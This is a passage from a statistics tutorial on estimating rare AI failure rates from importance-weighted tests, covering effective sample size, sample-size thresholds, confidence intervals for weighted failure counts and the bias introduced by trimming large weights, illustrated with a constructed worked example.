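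The formula also never returns less than 1, even when the true variance is infinite and the true effective sample size is therefore 0. A table with a few strata cannot have infinite variance, since every weight in it is finite, but the variance can be very large for long agent runs. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of 100 steps, taking the riskier one half of the time in the tests and 70 percent of the time in deployment. The average squared weight is 1.16 per step and about 2.8 million for the whole run. By Kong's approximation, 100,000 runs would be equivalent to 0.04 direct runs. The formula applied to the sampled weights would still return at least 1, and usually more, because the largest weights are too rare to appear in the sample.

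Elvira and colleagues also give an example with rare events. They estimate how often a draw from a standard normal distribution lies further than some threshold from zero, and they draw from that same distribution. Every weight is 1, so the effective sample size always equals the number of draws, but the relative error grows without limit as the threshold rises and the event becomes rarer. With 100,000 draws, about 270 lie beyond a threshold of 3, and the relative error is about 6 percent. About six lie beyond a threshold of 4, and the error is 40 percent. At a threshold of 5, most samples of this size contain no such draws, and the error exceeds 400 percent.

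In this example even the exact effective sample size is n, so a better approximation would not help. The measure compares weighted tests with direct ones, and direct tests are a poor way to find rare failures. Reporting an effective sample size of 16,600 therefore doesn't show whether 16,600 tests are enough.

A low effective sample size can also mislead. Owen simulated a software project of ten tasks with random durations to estimate the chance that it would take more than 70 days. Stretching the durations of the four critical tasks made overruns common, and the weights corrected for this. The effective sample size was only about 7,470 out of 200,000 draws, but the estimate of 3.2 per 100,000 had a standard error of about 1 percent, and its variance was about 1,200 times smaller than that of direct simulation. The overruns had small weights because the simulation produced them far more often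 than the real process would.

Despite these faults, the formula remains the most common choice, according to *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026). The paper studies a family of alternatives that penalise large weights more or less severely. One is *perplexity*, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised weights, and another is the reciprocal of the largest normalised weight. In the worked example, perplexity gives about 59,000 and the reciprocal gives about 3,100. The choice of measure changes the answer nearly twentyfold, but none of the measures takes into account which tests failed.

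### The effective number of failures

Elvira and colleagues suggest a different remedy, which is to multiply each weight by the size of the outcome before applying the formula. They propose this as a natural extension and do not develop it further. For an outcome of 0 or 1 it becomes very simple, since every test that passed drops out:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i y_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2 y_i}$$

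This is the *effective number of failures*. In the worked example it is 47² divided by 920.5, or 2.4. The evaluator observed 20 failures and the general formula gave an effective number of about 8, but they count as only 2.4 when estimating the deployment rate.

The number is useful because it fixes the relative error. The estimated variance of the plain estimate is the sum of the failures' squared weights over n², and the estimate itself is the sum of their weights over n. Dividing the variance by the square of the estimate gives 1/k_eff, so the relative standard error is about

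$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_{\text{eff}}}}$$

For k_eff = 2.4, the relative error is the 65 percent found above. The self-normalised estimate has almost the same relative error, because the tests that passed add only about 0.13 to the 920.5. A relative error of 10 percent requires 100 effective failures, the same as the number of ordinary failures required in direct testing. With the worked example's mix of tests, getting that many would take about 4.2 million tests.

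If we draw two of the failures at random, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights, the probability of drawing the same failure twice is 1/k_eff. It is 42 percent here, but would be 5 percent for 20 equally weighted failures. This interpretation is adapted from one that Martino and Elvira give for the general formula.

The effective number of failures can be misleading because it depends on which failures happened to occur. If the true failure rate in stratum D is 1 in 500, a set of 500 tests from that stratum will contain no failure about 37 percent of the time. The 19 failures in the other strata would then give an estimate of 17 per 100,000 and an effective number of failures of 14. The estimate would be far too low, but its apparent relative error would be only 27 percent. A small k_eff is therefore good evidence that an estimate is imprecise, but a large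 one is reassuring only if every stratum with a large weight has had enough tests to produce failures.

### How many tests a weighted estimate needs

Variance is one way to judge how many tests are enough, but a few enormous weights can make it very large, or infinite, even when the estimate is nearly always close to the truth. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, therefore treats a small mean squared error as sufficient for success but not necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, asked instead how many draws it takes for the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability.

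In general, the required number of draws is roughly the exponential of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the weight over the target distribution. Logarithms dampen extreme weights, so this number can be far lower than an estimate based on the variance. For the agent that takes 100 steps, the exponential of the divergence is about 3,700, while the average squared weight is 2.8 million.

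That result concerns the absolute error, which is of little use for rare failures. For the covered traffic in the worked example, the exponential of the divergence is about 1.7, so the theorem would put the threshold at two tests. Two tests would almost certainly find no failures, and an estimate of zero is indeed within 0.0005 of the truth. What an evaluator needs is for the ratio of the estimate to the true rate to be close to 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate theorem for this, in which the average runs over the deployment contexts that fail and each weight is divided by the failure rate. The threshold is

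$$n^{*}=\exp\!\left(\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{w(x)}{R}\;\Big|\;\text{deployment failure}\right]\right)$$

$$=\frac{1}{R}\,\exp\!\left(\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log w(x)\;\Big|\;\text{deployment failure}\right]\right)$$

The factor 1/R is the number of direct tests that would produce one failure on average. The other factor is the geometric mean of the weights of deployment failures. If all the weights are 1, this mean is also 1, and the threshold is 1/R. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulating rare events, derives the same threshold for direct sampling.

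The theorem requires weights that average 1 over the tests, so the worked example has to leave out unattended agents and cover only the other 94 percent of traffic. This raises the failure rate to 50 per 100,000 and divides every weight by 0.94. Of the deployment failures in that traffic, about 11 percent are in stratum A, 13 percent each in B and C, and 64 percent in D. The average logarithm of their weights is about 2.25, and its exponential is about 9.5. Since 1/R is 2,000, the threshold is about 2,000 × 9.5, or 19,000 tests.

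The calculation uses the estimated failure rate of stratum D, which rests on one failure, but that uncertainty matters less here than one might expect. The threshold would be about 12,000 if the true rate in D were a quarter of the estimate, and about 13,000 if it were five times the estimate. In general, though, Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that their theory may have little practical use, because computing the threshold requires detailed knowledge of the target distribution. They propose a separate test for convergence, based on the largest weight's share of the total.

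### Near the threshold

An evaluation can pass the threshold and still give an inaccurate estimate. The one in the worked example had 100,000 tests, about five times the threshold, but its relative standard error is 65 percent. The table shows what would happen with different numbers of tests in the same mix if the true failure rates equalled the observed ones.

| Tests | Expected failures in stratum D | Chance of no failure in D | Relative standard error |
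|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 0.19 | 83% | 148% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 20% |
| 4,200,000 | 42 | practically zero | 10% |

At 19,000 tests, five in six evaluations would find no failure among supervised agents, and their estimates would centre on 17 per 100,000 instead of 47. In most of the others, one failure in D would raise the estimate to around 175. Li and colleagues describe the low estimates as the typical result of too few samples, with the estimate systematically too low because the draws that carry most of the weight have not yet appeared.

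The theorem itself consists of two inequalities. If n is the threshold times e^t, for some positive t, the average relative error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat R}{R}-1\right|\le e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{\Pr\!\left(\log w>\overline{\log w}+\tfrac{t}{2}\;\Big|\;\text{failure}\right)}$$

where the bar marks the average over deployment failures. If n is the threshold divided by e^t, then for any δ between 0 and 1

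$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{\hat R}{R}\ge 1-\delta\right)\le e^{-t/2}+\frac{1}{1-\delta}\Pr\!\left(\log w\le\overline{\log w}-\tfrac{t}{2}\;\Big|\;\text{failure}\right)$$

The first inequality guarantees a good estimate well above the threshold, and the second shows that the estimate is poor well below it. Both results depend on how tightly the log weights of failures cluster around their average. In the large statistical physics systems that Chatterjee and Diaconis had in mind, the log weights vary little relative to their size, so the change from poor to good estimates is abrupt on a logarithmic scale.

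A table of strata has no such regularity. In the worked example, the log weights of deployment failures have a standard deviation of about 1.65, which corresponds to a factor of 5.2. The range within one standard deviation of the threshold therefore runs from 3,600 to 98,000 tests. At 100,000 tests, the first inequality only limits the average relative error to 226 percent, which is more than the 100 percent error an evaluator would make by always reporting a rate of zero.

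The guarantee improves slowly even when the sample size is far above the threshold. Li and colleagues point out that the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, whereas a standard error shrinks with the square root. To bring the bound down to 10 percent, the evaluator in the worked example would need about 190 million tests, against 4.2 million by the variance formula. The constants are worse for the version of the theorem that covers self-normalised estimates of any quantity. Owen calculated that 95 percent confidence under that version requires a sample size of more than 6.55 trillion times the exponential of the divergence. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they aimed only to show that the upper and lower limits on the sample size match, not to find the best error bounds.

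The theorem is most useful when the variance cannot serve as a guide. Li and colleagues give an example in which the target is a standard normal distribution, the sampling distribution is a normal with half the variance, and the event is a value above some cutoff. The weights grow so fast in the tail that the variance is infinite, but the divergence is finite and the theorem still applies. For one standard method of simulating rare events, Li and colleagues found that the two approaches agree: as the event becomes rarer, the thresholds they give grow at the same rate. In the worked example, where all weights are finite and the variance is easy to estimate, the effective number of failures is the more informative guide.

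### An exact condition

The theorem left open what happens in the range around the threshold. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, closed this gap. They consider a sequence of problems in which the failures may become ever rarer while the number of tests grows, and ask when the ratio of the estimate to the true rate converges to 1. It does so exactly when, for a failure drawn at random from deployment, the quantity

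$$\frac{w(x)}{nR}$$

converges to zero in probability. The denominator nR is the expected total of the weighted failures. The condition therefore means that a typical deployment failure, if it turned up in the tests, would make up a negligible part of the estimate.

Their result describes a limit and sets no cut-off for a single evaluation, but an evaluator can still compute the ratio. It is 2/47, or about 4 percent, for long documents and 30/47, or 64 percent, for supervised agents, which account for most deployment failures. Reducing the ratio for supervised agents to 1 percent would take about 6.4 million tests in the same mix.

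Beh and colleagues also distinguish how many draws a method needs before it works from how fast it then converges. In a test case with normal distributions, a well-chosen sampling distribution gives a consistent estimate as long as the number of draws grows, however slowly and however rare the event, while direct sampling needs many more than 1/R draws. But the weights have such heavy tails that Beh and colleagues expect direct sampling to converge faster once both methods work. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) also studies sample sizes, but replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a broader family of measures of how far two distributions differ.

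A weighted estimate cannot converge unless the expected number of observed failures grows without limit. Beh and colleagues prove that this growth is not enough, which may be the most useful result in their paper for someone reading an evaluation report. In the worked example, suppose the evaluator adds 900,000 short chats to the 100,000 tests, and the system fails in them at the same rate as before. The number of observed failures rises from 20 to about 170. The 500 tests of supervised agents are now a tenth as large a share of the total, so their weight rises from 30 to 300. Their one failure still supplies 30 of the estimated 47 failures per 100,000, and the effective number of failures is still 2.4.

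## Confidence limits and warning signs when few failures carry the estimate

The most misleading result in the worked example looks precise. As the previous section explained, if the true failure rates equal the observed ones, about 37 percent of evaluations will find no failure among supervised agents (stratum D) and will estimate about 17 per 100,000 instead of 47. The standard error of that estimate is only 4.5, so the usual 95 percent interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from 8 to 26, far below the true value of 47.

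The standard error shrinks because the evaluator calculates it from the same failures as the estimate. Without the failure in D, the estimate falls by 30 and the sum of squared weights used to calculate the variance falls from 920.5 to 20.5. The real uncertainty is no smaller, since estimates from many repetitions of the evaluation would still vary with a standard error of about 30, but the evaluator can't tell this from the failures in this one evaluation.

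With these failure rates, the normal interval contains the true value in only about 63 percent of evaluations, and when it misses, it nearly always lies below the true value. When D shows one failure, the interval contains 47 but runs from −12 to 106, even though a failure rate cannot be negative.

The chance of finding no failures in a stratum is about e^(−m), where m is the number of failures expected there. If D had two expected failures instead of one, this chance would be 14 percent, and with three it would be 5 percent. The stratum's weight affects how far the estimate falls when no failures are found, but not the chance of finding none.

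### A small estimated variance does not prove convergence

In importance sampling, a common practice is to stop once the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this rule is unsound. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size

$$n \le \varepsilon^{-2}\,2^{\,1+\varepsilon^{-3}}$$

at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This sample size depends only on the tolerance. It is the same for every pair of distributions and for every outcome whose mean square is at most 1, which includes any failure coded as 0 or 1. But the number of draws needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large, so in hard enough problems the rule will probably declare success too early.

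The limit on n is enormous, about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem does not show how soon the rule fails in practice. To illustrate failure at practical sample sizes, Chatterjee and Diaconis draw the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweight the draws to represent a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The quantity they average is always 1, so the correct answer is 1. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small from one draw to a million, so it gives no warning when the estimate is far off.

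A rough calculation shows why. In 1,000 draws from the fair coin, the highest count is usually about 65 or 66 heads. The biased coin produces counts that low only about a fifth of the time, so the estimate is typically around 0.2, with a standard error of 0.1 or less. The 100-step agent in the previous section has the same weights.

A small estimated variance is therefore necessary but not sufficient for convergence. The theorem does not cover the self-normalised versions that people more often use. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that these have the same defect, but have not proved it.

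### The largest weight's share of the total

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check, the share of the total weight that belongs to the single heaviest draw:

$$Q_n=\frac{\max_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

They average this share over repeated samples of size n and accept n as large enough if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the coin example, the check correctly detects that the estimate has not converged when samples are small. They also prove that the average share must become small if the estimate converges.

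The reverse does not always hold, and they give a counterexample. Suppose the tests draw uniformly from N contexts, but one context makes up about half of deployment traffic. Its weight is about N/2, and every other context has a weight of 0.5. With 100 million contexts and 100,000 tests, 99.9 percent of evaluations would miss that context. The heaviest test would then hold only 0.001 percent of the total weight, even though the evaluation had missed half of the traffic. If the weights are on an absolute scale, their average reveals the problem, because it is 0.5 instead of 1.

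The worked example passes the check easily, because one test of a supervised agent holds only 30/94,000, or 0.03 percent, of the total weight. But the check covers all the tests, and only 20 of them failed. Among those failures, the heaviest holds 30/47, or 64 percent, of the weight. Checking only the failures can also mislead, because the largest share falls to 2/17, or 12 percent, when D shows no failure.

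It is safer to divide the largest weight of any test, passed or failed, by the weighted total of the failures. When D has no failures, that ratio is 30/17, or 176 percent, so a single failure among the supervised agents would nearly triple the estimate.

### The tail of the weights

When the weights come from a classifier, almost every test has a different weight, and the pattern among the largest gives some indication of whether even larger ones are still to come. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, turn this into a diagnostic. From n draws they take the largest weights, as many as the smaller of n/5 and 3√n, and fit a *generalized Pareto distribution* to them. Above a cutoff u, this distribution gives the probability of exceeding the cutoff by more than t as

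$$\Pr(w>u+t \mid w>u)=\left(1+\frac{k\,t}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k}$$

Here σ sets the scale and k the shape. The probability of extreme weights falls more slowly when k is larger. The variance is finite only if k is below 0.5, and the mean only if k is below 1.

Below 0.5, the ordinary central limit theorem applies. Between 0.5 and 0.7, Vehtari and colleagues still find their estimates reliable, provided that the evaluator has smoothed the largest weights using the fitted curve. Above 0.7 they advise against relying on the result. Their rule of thumb for the minimum number of draws is

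$$n_{\min}=10^{\,1/(1-k)}$$

The required number of draws is 100 for k = 0.5, about 2,200 for 0.7, 100,000 for 0.8 and 10 billion for 0.9. An evaluator with 100,000 tests might therefore accept values up to 0.8, but Vehtari and colleagues keep the limit at 0.7 even for large samples. Above 0.7, bias exceeds random error and the estimated standard error becomes unreliable. Even at 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, while ordinary sampling needs four times as many.

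The diagnostic can be useful even when the weights are bounded, which guarantees that their variance is finite. In one experiment, Vehtari and colleagues took 10,000 draws from a heavy-tailed distribution and reweighted them to a normal one in up to 1,024 dimensions. The weights were always bounded, but in 1,024 dimensions the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any weight in the sample. By 128 dimensions only a few draws had any practical weight, and the fitted k signalled the problem. Vehtari and colleagues concede that their diagnostic could also fail in an artificial case like Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample, but report that they have not seen this in their simulations and applications, except with very small samples.

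The method is poorly suited to a table of strata. In the worked example, the rule selects the 948 largest weights, but 500 of these are 30 and the other 448 are 2, and a smooth curve can't describe just two values. The evaluator can read the largest weight directly from the table anyway.

### Too few failures to fit a tail

Vehtari and colleagues recommend also fitting the tail of the weighted outcome (the weight multiplied by the quantity being averaged) and using the larger k. In principle this suits rare failures, because the weights that matter are those of the tests that failed. But the weighted outcome is zero for every test that passed, so 928 of its 948 largest values in the worked example are zeros.

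The evaluator could apply the method to the 20 failures alone. The rule would then fit the curve to the largest fifth, which is four values: 30, 2, 2 and 2. For small samples, Vehtari and colleagues also pull the estimate, k, towards 0.5, as if ten further observations supported that value. With four real observations, the adjusted estimate is (4k + 5)/14, so the default has more weight than the data. Their threshold for 20 draws is about 0.23, so the check would give a warning for almost any data. The warning is appropriate, but counting the failures would have been enough to justify it.

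Even with 20 values in the tail, the standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.38 for k when k is 0.7. Reducing the standard error to 0.1, which is barely enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0.5, takes nearly 300 tail values.

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in an earlier version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, avoided the zeros by multiplying each weight by √(1 + h²), where h is the outcome. This raises the weight of a failure, coded as 1, by 41 percent and leaves the weights of passed tests unchanged. The fitted tail would then come almost entirely from passed tests. The 2024 version drops this formula because the formula can mix two different tails and understate k.

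### The gamma interval

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare disease rates between populations of different ages. They weight the cases in each age group by the group's share of a standard population divided by its share of the population studied. Some groups have few people and large weights. Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, developed a confidence interval for these rates. It applies directly to weighted failures, with strata in place of age groups.

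Fay and Feuer start from the exact interval for an unweighted count of x failures, which follows from a link between the Poisson and gamma distributions. The upper limit is the expected count at which x or fewer failures would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. Its formula contains x + 1, the next count that could have occurred. With weights, the next possible total is not obvious, since another failure could add 0.5, 1, 2 or 30. They use the largest possible addition, hoping that the upper limit will then never be too low.

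Write T for the sum of the failures' weights, V for the sum of their squared weights, and w_max for the largest weight in any stratum, including those without failures. The limits are

$$L=\frac{V}{2T}\,\chi^2_{d_L,\,0.025}\qquad d_L=\frac{2T^2}{V}$$

$$U=\frac{V+w_{\max}^2}{2(T+w_{\max})}\,\chi^2_{d_U,\,0.975}\qquad d_U=\frac{2(T+w_{\max})^2}{V+w_{\max}^2}$$

where χ² with subscripts d and p is the value below which a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom falls with probability p. Dividing L and U by the number of tests gives limits for the failure rate. The degrees of freedom for the lower limit are twice the effective number of failures. If all weights are equal, the formulas reduce to the exact Poisson interval.

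With one failure in D, T is 47 and V is 920.5. The lower limit has 4.8 degrees of freedom and is 7 per 100,000. For the upper limit, T + 30 is 77 and V + 900 is 1,820.5, so it has 6.5 degrees of freedom and is 180 per 100,000. With no failure in D, T is 17 and V is 20.5, and the interval runs from 9 to 122, which is wide but contains 47. The limit of 122 would be too low only if supervised agents failed at about 700 per 100,000 or more, and 500 tests would then find no failure at most about 3 percent of the time. *ageadjust.direct*, by Fay and Aragon, is an R function that calculates the interval.

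### How well the gamma interval has performed

Fay and Feuer tested their method on a real example much like an empty stratum D. They used records of babies born with Down's syndrome in Michigan from 1950 to 1964, adjusted for the mother's age. Among fifth or later children, 740 had the condition. Mothers under 20 had only 327 of these births and none of the cases, but their age group had a weight of 34.63. No other group's weight was above 1.07. The adjusted rate was 75.5 per 100,000, and a single case among the youngest mothers would have raised it to 110.2.

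Two competing methods gave upper limits of about 84, while the gamma limit was 188. Fay and Feuer then simulated the data 10,000 times, assuming that the youngest mothers had the rate found among all mothers under 20. The competing methods' upper limits fell below the true rate in 16 and 20 percent of the simulations, although a 95 percent interval should allow this at most 2.5 percent of the time. The gamma limit never fell below the true rate. The other methods' limits were too low this often despite the 740 cases, because none of those cases were in the group with the largest weight.

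A minimum number of failures is therefore a poor safeguard. Morris, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of stability of directly standardized rates for sparse data*, used simulations to find such a minimum for rates in England. As of 2022, the US National Center for Health Statistics suppressed or flagged death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths, and it was considering a minimum of 10. The worked example has 20 failures, so it would meet even the 20-death minimum.

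The gamma interval is often wider than it needs to be. Tiwari, Clegg and Zou (2006), in *Efficient interval estimation for age-adjusted cancer rates*, shortened it by spreading the one extra case evenly over all groups, which replaces the largest weight with the average. In their simulations of deaths from tongue cancer in US states, the shorter interval still contained the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. But in their main simulation, age groups with no recorded deaths had a true rate of zero, so those groups could never make the estimate too low. A further simulation using national rates for each age group gave very similar results.

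In the worked example, the shorter interval is risky. With no failure in D, its upper limit is 64. If the true failure rate for supervised agents were 400 per 100,000, the true total would be 77. About 13 percent of evaluations would then find no failure in D, and nearly all of those would have an upper limit below the true total.

Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, found a similar pattern in simulated death rates for US counties. The original gamma interval reached 95 percent coverage almost everywhere. Coverage for the shorter intervals sometimes fell below 95 percent when the standard deviation of the weights was more than half their mean. Among 443 counties with widely varying weights and 10 to 19 Hispanic deaths from all causes, the original interval reached 95 percent coverage in every county, while the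 version by Tiwari and colleagues reached it in 81 percent of them. In the worked example, the standard deviation of the four weights is about 1.7 times their mean.

Talih and colleagues also gave age groups without observed deaths a true rate of zero, so their simulations provide little evidence about what happens when a heavily weighted stratum has no observed failures. They note that nobody has found an exact interval for weighted rates or proved that the Fay–Feuer interval always reaches its stated coverage. The support for using it comes from simulations, and the Michigan one is the most relevant to rare AI failures.

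The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Evaluators often run many variations of one prompt, and these tend to fail together. Fay and Feuer suggest replacing V with a variance estimate that allows for such clustering. An evaluator could obtain this estimate by comparing results between groups of related prompts.

### A separate limit for each stratum

An evaluator can also calculate exact Poisson limits for each stratum to see where the uncertainty comes from. The table gives 95 percent limits for the worked example. A stratum's contribution to the total is its failure rate multiplied by its share of traffic.

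| Stratum (constructed data) | Failures / tests | Failure rate within stratum, per 100,000 | Contribution to total, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short chat | 10 / 60,000 | 8 to 31 | 2.4 to 9.2 |
| B: coding help | 6 / 30,000 | 7 to 44 | 2.2 to 13 |
| C: long documents | 3 / 9,500 | 7 to 92 | 1.2 to 18 |
| D: supervised agents, one failure | 1 / 500 | 5 to 1,114 | 0.8 to 167 |
| D: supervised agents, no failure | 0 / 500 | 0 to 738 | 0 to 111 |

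With no failures in D, the upper limit for its contribution is 111 per 100,000, more than six times the estimate for all four strata together. Someone who sees only the overall standard error of 4.5 would miss this.

Adding the four upper limits does not give a 95 percent limit for the total, because each can be wrong. To guarantee 95 percent, the evaluator can divide the permitted error equally among the strata and calculate each limit at 98.75 percent confidence. The sums then form a valid interval whatever the weights are, provided the failure counts follow independent Poisson distributions. The guarantee makes the interval wider, because it allows for all the strata being at their limits at once.

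| Method | One failure in D | No failure in D |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | −12 to 106 | 8 to 26 |
| Gamma, average weight (Tiwari and colleagues) | 7 to 139 | 9 to 64 |
| Gamma, largest weight (Fay and Feuer) | 7 to 180 | 9 to 122 |
| Sum of stratum limits, guaranteed | 4 to 262 | 4 to 200 |

All four intervals treat the weights as known and cover only strata A to D, with no allowance for unattended agents. The Fay–Feuer interval is a sensible choice for most reports, but the guaranteed interval is better when underestimating the failure rate would be dangerous.

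### The order of the checks

The first checks should be those that do not use the test outcomes, because a lucky absence of failures cannot affect them.

1. Average the weights, if they are on an absolute scale. The average should be close to 1. In the worked example it is 0.94, because unattended agents went untested.
2. Examine the largest weights. For a table of strata, this means comparing each weight with the number of tests behind it. For classifier weights, calculate the largest share and the Pareto k, and do not rely on the estimate if k is above 0.7.
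3. Calculate an exact upper limit for every stratum, including those with no failures. If one stratum's possible contribution is larger than the whole estimate, the tests have not settled the failure rate.
4. Calculate the Fay–Feuer interval for the total and report it with the estimate.
5. Only then look at the standard error and the effective number of failures. The normal interval is acceptable if it nearly agrees with the gamma interval.

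## Trimming large weights and the bias it adds

*Trimming* limits how much any one test can count by replacing every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. In the worked example, a cap of 10 leaves strata A to C unchanged and cuts the weight of supervised agents (stratum D) from 30 to 10. The estimate falls from 47 to 27 per 100,000, and its standard error falls from 30 to 11. But if the observed failure rates are the true ones, repeated evaluations with this cap would average around 27 per 100,000, when the correct figure is 47.

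The name for this operation varies between fields. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, call it truncation and use "trimming" for discarding the affected cases. Survey statisticians generally call it trimming, as this section does.

### Rules for setting the cap

The simplest rule is to cap weights at a fixed number. Bembom and van der Laan (2008), in *Data-adaptive selection of the truncation level for Inverse-Probability-of-Treatment-Weighted estimators*, describe caps of 10 or 20 as the most common practice in their field. They find this highly unsatisfactory because larger samples generally need less trimming, but a fixed cap stays the same whatever the sample size.

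Survey statisticians often derive the cap from the weights. *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys* (Potter and Zheng, 2015) compares several such rules. One rule, from a US school testing programme called the National Assessment of Educational Progress, limits each squared weight to ten times the average squared weight. The statistician cuts any larger weight to that limit, spreads the excess over the other weights to keep the total the same, and repeats until every weight complies. Another rule sets the cap at the median weight plus four or five times the interquartile range. In 1,000 simulated samples, the second cap hardly varied, whereas the school-testing cap depended on the largest weight in the sample.

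Epidemiologists often set the cap at a percentile of the weights. In the worked example, even a cap at the 99th percentile removes 28 of the 30 weighted failures in stratum D. Supervised agents have the largest weights but make up only 0.5 percent of the tests, so the 99th percentile is 2, the weight of long documents.

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, sets the cap at the square root of the number of tests, for weights that average about 1. With 100,000 tests the cap is 316, which changes nothing in the worked example because every weight is below it. The cap matters more for long agent runs, such as the 50-step runs discussed earlier, whose average squared weight is 117. About 8 percent of those runs in deployment would have weights above 316.

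Vehtari and colleagues smooth the largest weights instead of cutting them all to the same value. They fit a generalized Pareto curve to the M largest weights, as for their tail diagnostic, and replace the z-th smallest of these with the curve's value at the quantile (z − ½)/M. They then cap the results at the largest original weight. In their experiments, the bias of plain trimming grew faster than that of smoothing as the tail became heavier. But smoothing can raise some weights while lowering others, so we can't tell in advance whether it will raise or lower a failure rate. It also makes little sense for a table of strata, because the curve would give different weights to 500 tests of the same kind, and the weight of the one failure would depend on how the software ordered the ties.

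An evaluator can also drop thinly covered contexts. *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006) studied this for comparisons of treated and untreated people, and found that discarding everyone whose estimated probability of treatment lies outside 0.1 to 0.9 is close to the most precise choice for a wide range of distributions. With equally large samples of tests and deployment contexts, a 0.9 probability that a context comes from deployment corresponds to a weight of 9, so the rule would drop stratum D. The lower limit is unnecessary here, since a test with a tiny weight does no harm. The resulting estimate covers 79 percent of traffic, and the evaluator has to restrict the claim to that portion.

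The table applies these rules to the worked example.

| Rule | Cap | Estimate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No trimming | none | 47 |
| Square root of the number of tests | 316 | 47 |
| Fixed cap of 20 | 20 | 37 |
| Fixed cap of 10 | 10 | 27 |
| School-testing rule, excess spread over other weights | 3.5 | 23 |
| Median plus five interquartile ranges | 3 | 20 |
| 99th percentile | 2 | 19 |
| Dropping stratum D | none | 22, for 79% of traffic |

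These rules give estimates from 19 to 47 for the same traffic, although all of them have accepted uses elsewhere and an evaluator can apply any of them without looking at the failures first.

### Why the plain estimate can only fall

Write (w − c)₊ for the amount by which a weight exceeds the cap, or zero if it does not. A trimmed weight is then w − (w − c)₊, and the expected value of the trimmed plain estimate is

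$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\min(w,c)\,f\right]=\mathbb{E}_q[w f]-\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[(w-c)_+\,f\right]$$

The first term on the right is the expected value without trimming, and the second is the bias. Neither (w − c)₊ nor the failure probability f can be negative, so trimming can only lower the estimated failure rate or leave it unchanged. Ionides gives the same bias formula for outcomes of any kind, where the bias can have either sign. Its direction is known here because a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0.

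For a table of strata, where p and q are a stratum's shares of traffic and tests and f is its failure rate, the loss is

$$B(c)=\sum_s \left(p_s-c\,q_s\right)_+ f_s$$

The bracket is a share of deployment traffic. A cap of c lets the tests in a stratum represent at most c times their share of all tests, and the estimate counts any traffic beyond that as having no failures. With a cap of 15, the 0.5 percent of tests in stratum D can represent 7.5 percent of traffic. The estimate omits the failures in the other 7.5 percent, which would have added 15 per 100,000 at stratum D's rate of 200 per 100,000.

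In return, trimming limits the variance of the estimate to at most cR/n, where R is the untrimmed rate, however large the original weights were, because no trimmed weight exceeds c. Ionides uses this to show that the estimate approaches the true rate if the cap grows without limit but more slowly than the number of tests. A cap that grows as the square root of the number of tests is a compromise between those two requirements. In one of Ionides's simulations, a cap that grew as the fourth root of the sample size did badly in large samples because the bias overtook the variance, while one that grew as the three-quarter power removed too little variance.

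A fixed cap gives no such assurance. If the evaluator ran ten million tests in the same mix with a cap of 15, the estimate would only settle more tightly around 32. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* notes that trimming in medical studies leaves a bias even in unlimited samples. In the 1,000 simulated datasets in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, trimming made the estimated survival curves more stable but biased them, because the people with extreme weights often came from groups in which one of the treatment conditions was rare but informative. The 500 tests of supervised agents are similarly rare but informative.

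### The self-normalised estimate can err either way

The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights, so trimming shrinks its denominator as well. Let μ be the failure rate in the covered traffic, δ the share of that traffic lost to the cap, and r the failure rate within the lost part. In large samples the trimmed estimate approaches

$$\frac{\mu-\delta r}{1-\delta}$$

Subtracting μ gives the bias:

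$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(\mu-r)$$

The evaluator in effect assumes that the lost traffic fails at the same rate as the remaining traffic. The estimate is too low if the lost traffic fails more often and too high if it fails less often.

In the worked example, μ is 50 per 100,000. A cap of 15 removes 7.5 of the 94 percentage points of covered traffic, so δ is about 0.08. Since r is 200, the bias is −13, and the estimate falls from 50 to 37. If supervised agents never failed, the same cap would raise the estimate from 18 to 20. Because r cannot be negative, the upward error is at most δ/(1 − δ) of the true rate, or about 9 percent here. The only limit on the relative downward error is that the estimate cannot fall below zero.

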